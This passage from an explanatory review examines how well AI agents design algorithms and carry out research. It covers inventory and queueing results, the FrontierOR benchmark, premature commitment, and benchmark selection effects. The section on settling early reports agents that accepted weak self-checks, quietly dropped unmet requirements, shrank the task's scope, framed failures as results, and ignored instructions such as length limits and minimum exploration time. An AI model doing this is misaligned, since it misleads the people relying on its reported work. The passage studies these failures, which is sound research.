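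Lyu and colleagues also asked the models for engineering improvements instead of new methods. This raised the scores of the weaker models but not those of Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the tendency to tune rather than invent may already have been weakening in the stronger models of early 2026.

#### Small changes that are enough to win

Refinement can still beat a human reference. For the stock problems with fixed delivery times, gpt-5.6-sol started from a known rule, which predicts how much stock will be left when a new order arrives and orders enough to reach a target. The model added a term for uncertainty:

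order = target − expected stock − γ × standard deviation of the stock.

The algorithm chooses the target and γ by simulation. In Baek's later analysis, the best γ was negative in all 19 cases, so the algorithm orders more when the future stock is harder to predict. The new term lowered costs by 0.45% on average compared with the known rule. The benchmark did not include the known rule, so part of the model's lead over the human reference came from using that rule.

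On the larger queueing networks, the model's algorithm was a variant of a rule from 2005. After Baek tuned both, they performed almost equally well.

The model didn't always need feedback to produce such algorithms. When Baek stopped it from running code, its algorithm for stock problems still beat the best tuned rule in all six cases that Baek re-tested. The algorithm could tune itself by simulation later, so the model only had to choose its structure. Feedback mattered more on the larger queueing networks, where removing it took the average result from 5.0% better than the human reference to 2.4% worse.

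#### What more computing and better models change

If agents mostly refine the design they start with, a larger budget should bring quick gains and then a plateau, at a level that depends on that design. Lyu and colleagues saw such a plateau on a hard deep-learning task, where more attempts and longer runs stopped helping before the agent reached the best human method.

The plateau can be high, however. *FrontierOR* (2026) describes a benchmark of 180 large optimisation problems from operations-research papers. A program succeeds on a test case if it finds a solution that meets all the constraints and is at most 1% worse than the solution from an expert-checked program using the commercial solver Gurobi, and does so at least as fast. On 50 hard problems from the benchmark, the best model succeeded on 51% of cases when it wrote one program without feedback on its quality. When agents could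 revise their programs after tests, the success rate rose to 78%.

Stronger models also choose better structures. On the same benchmark, they more often broke a problem into parts or wrote a specialised search, while weaker models tended to pass the whole problem to Gurobi. Some new structures, such as ChatGPT's construction for the second autocorrelation inequality, have come from AI without gradual search.

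### Settling early on one approach

An agent that starts with a poor design could still recover by abandoning it. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) calls it premature commitment when an agent settles on one interpretation so early that it misses useful revisions.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, observed this in what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper, and the researchers who wrote the paper graded the agent's answer as if it were a conference submission. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model's input data have changed since training.

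The agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and an open-source harness called OpenClaw. It had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing for experiments. The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the agent's initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own, and the agent did all the engineering without help. Kirgis and colleagues identify five causes of failure:

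- The agent misjudged what a publishable result requires, and relied on small, hand-picked or artificial data.
- When a reviewer criticised the design of a study, the agent added caveats instead of redesigning it.
- It corrected individual experiments but never restarted the project with a new approach.
- It left more than half of its budget for model use unspent.
- It gradually stopped following instructions, including limits on the paper's length.

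On the personas question, the agent planned to compare three methods over about 42 hours. It stopped exploring after five hours, when the first method had shown some positive results. On the other question, it rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then spent the remaining days arguing that no good detector was possible. In 15 rounds of review, the agent's own AI referees never recommended acceptance.

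A different model and harness didn't fix this. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, spent its whole $3,000 budget on the second question in just over two days and found more realistic data, but it produced no new contribution.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the answers. The agent had to submit a paper, which may have encouraged it to write up a negative result instead of reporting failure. Nobody gave human researchers the same question and six days to work on it. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also acknowledges that some of its co-authors are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and that the co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or were stuck on their first approach.

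Lee and colleagues found similar behaviour in a larger sample. In the records of 64 runs, agents accepted weak checks of their own work in 58, gave up on a requirement they had identified as unmet in 34, and reduced the scope of the task in 21. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol found that its method missed the required efficiency and did worse than the baseline on three new materials. It then wrote the paper around these results instead of trying another method.

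#### Does a score prevent this?

The tasks in both studies lack a single score, so an agent has to judge whether an approach has failed. A score makes failure easier to see, but agents on scored tasks also tend to stay with one approach. The agents that Yang and colleagues tested could make up to ten submissions but tried a median of only 3.5 different designs. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) reports that agents choosing training data rarely switched to another type of method once they had found one that worked. They mostly changed thresholds, proportions or random seeds, and these small changes often raised the score.

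The harness may cause part of this behaviour. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent never tried several approaches that its instructions listed. But when the same underlying model gained access to research papers, the share of its ideas that involved changing the code rose from a few percent to about three-quarters.

Researchers have tried to make agents more willing to change course:

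- *DeepRewind* (2026) adds software that blocks risky early conclusions and reverses those that new evidence contradicts. In agents that research questions and write reports, it reduced premature commitments by 59.1%, but the share of relevant findings they reported rose by only 3.6 percentage points.
- *When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap* (2026) describes chip-design research in which people told agents that the goal was achievable and, in some runs, that known approaches could not reach it. The researchers sent inadequate results back for more work.
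- Kirgis and colleagues set a minimum time for exploration, which their agents ignored.

If early commitment causes many losses, extra time in the same run should help little, while restarts that must use a different approach should help more. The first prediction fits the results of Lee and colleagues, who set no time limit and found that an agent's longer runs were no better than its shorter ones, though the longer runs may have been on harder problems. If early commitment is the cause, a better harness could raise win rates without a better model.

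### Benchmarks made of problems that agents fail

A benchmark can't rank agents if they all pass it, so benchmark creators have a reason to choose problems that current agents mostly fail. Mang and colleagues did this for the contest-style part of the first FrontierCS.

This kind of selection can lower the win rate considerably. Suppose there are 100 candidate problems, and the best agent always wins on 40, never wins on 40 and has an even chance on the other 20. Its win rate across all 100 is 50%. If the benchmark's creators run the agent once and keep only the problems it loses, they will keep about 50: the 40 it never wins and about 10 of the 20 on which it has an even chance. On a second run, the agent will win about five of those 50, or 10%.

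Agents can do better on problems chosen because they are hard for the human reference. The hard subset of *FrontierOR* contains problems that Gurobi solves slowly or can't finish within an hour. The best model's single programs succeeded on 51% of cases in this subset, compared with 39% on the full benchmark.

#### Two opposite results in operations research

Baek's study is a useful check because its test cases come from earlier papers that compared classical methods with machine learning, so they weren't selected for being cases where language models had failed. In all ten classes, gpt-5.6-sol's algorithms were on average within 0.1% of the best human reference, or better. *FrontierOR* tested the same model and 11 others, and none succeeded on more than 39% of cases. Better models therefore can't explain the difference between the two results.

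The tests differ in several other ways. Baek gave the model an exact mathematical description and time to run experiments, and scored only the quality of its solutions. *FrontierOR* describes each problem in ordinary language, uses much larger cases, and requires the program to be at least as fast as Gurobi.

How researchers describe a problem can greatly affect the result. When Baek asked for one algorithm to control any queueing network, instead of one for each type, the result on one small network went from optimal to 98% worse than optimal.

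The model's release date also matters. The table shows how far the models' algorithms were from the optimum on six inventory problems with short delivery times.

| Model | Released | Extra cost compared with the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.1 | November 2025 | 30% to 79% |
| gpt-5.4 | March 2026 | 1.7% to 3.3% |
| gpt-5.6-sol | July 2026 | At most 0.14% |

On a benchmark made of these problems, agents would have clearly lost in November 2025 and tied eight months later. If selection is important, agents should soon win most problems on an existing benchmark but start with a low win rate on each new one. They could then lose most problems on the newest benchmarks year after year, even while improving quickly.

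Selection doesn't explain every low result. Lee and colleagues chose their problems based on which scientists would take part and whether agents could do all the work by computer, not on whether agents failed. They still found no paper that met every condition.

A competition starting in January 2027 may help separate the effects of selection and strict rules. *The FrontierOR Challenge* (Wang, Hajek and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams will build agents for 60 of the benchmark's problems and then for new ones. Solutions will earn a graded score for quality within a time limit, so a program that is slightly worse or slower than Gurobi will no longer count as a failure. The organisers will also run several leading models. If those models score close to the reference on most problems, *FrontierOR*'s 39% will be due more to its strict rule than to poor algorithms.
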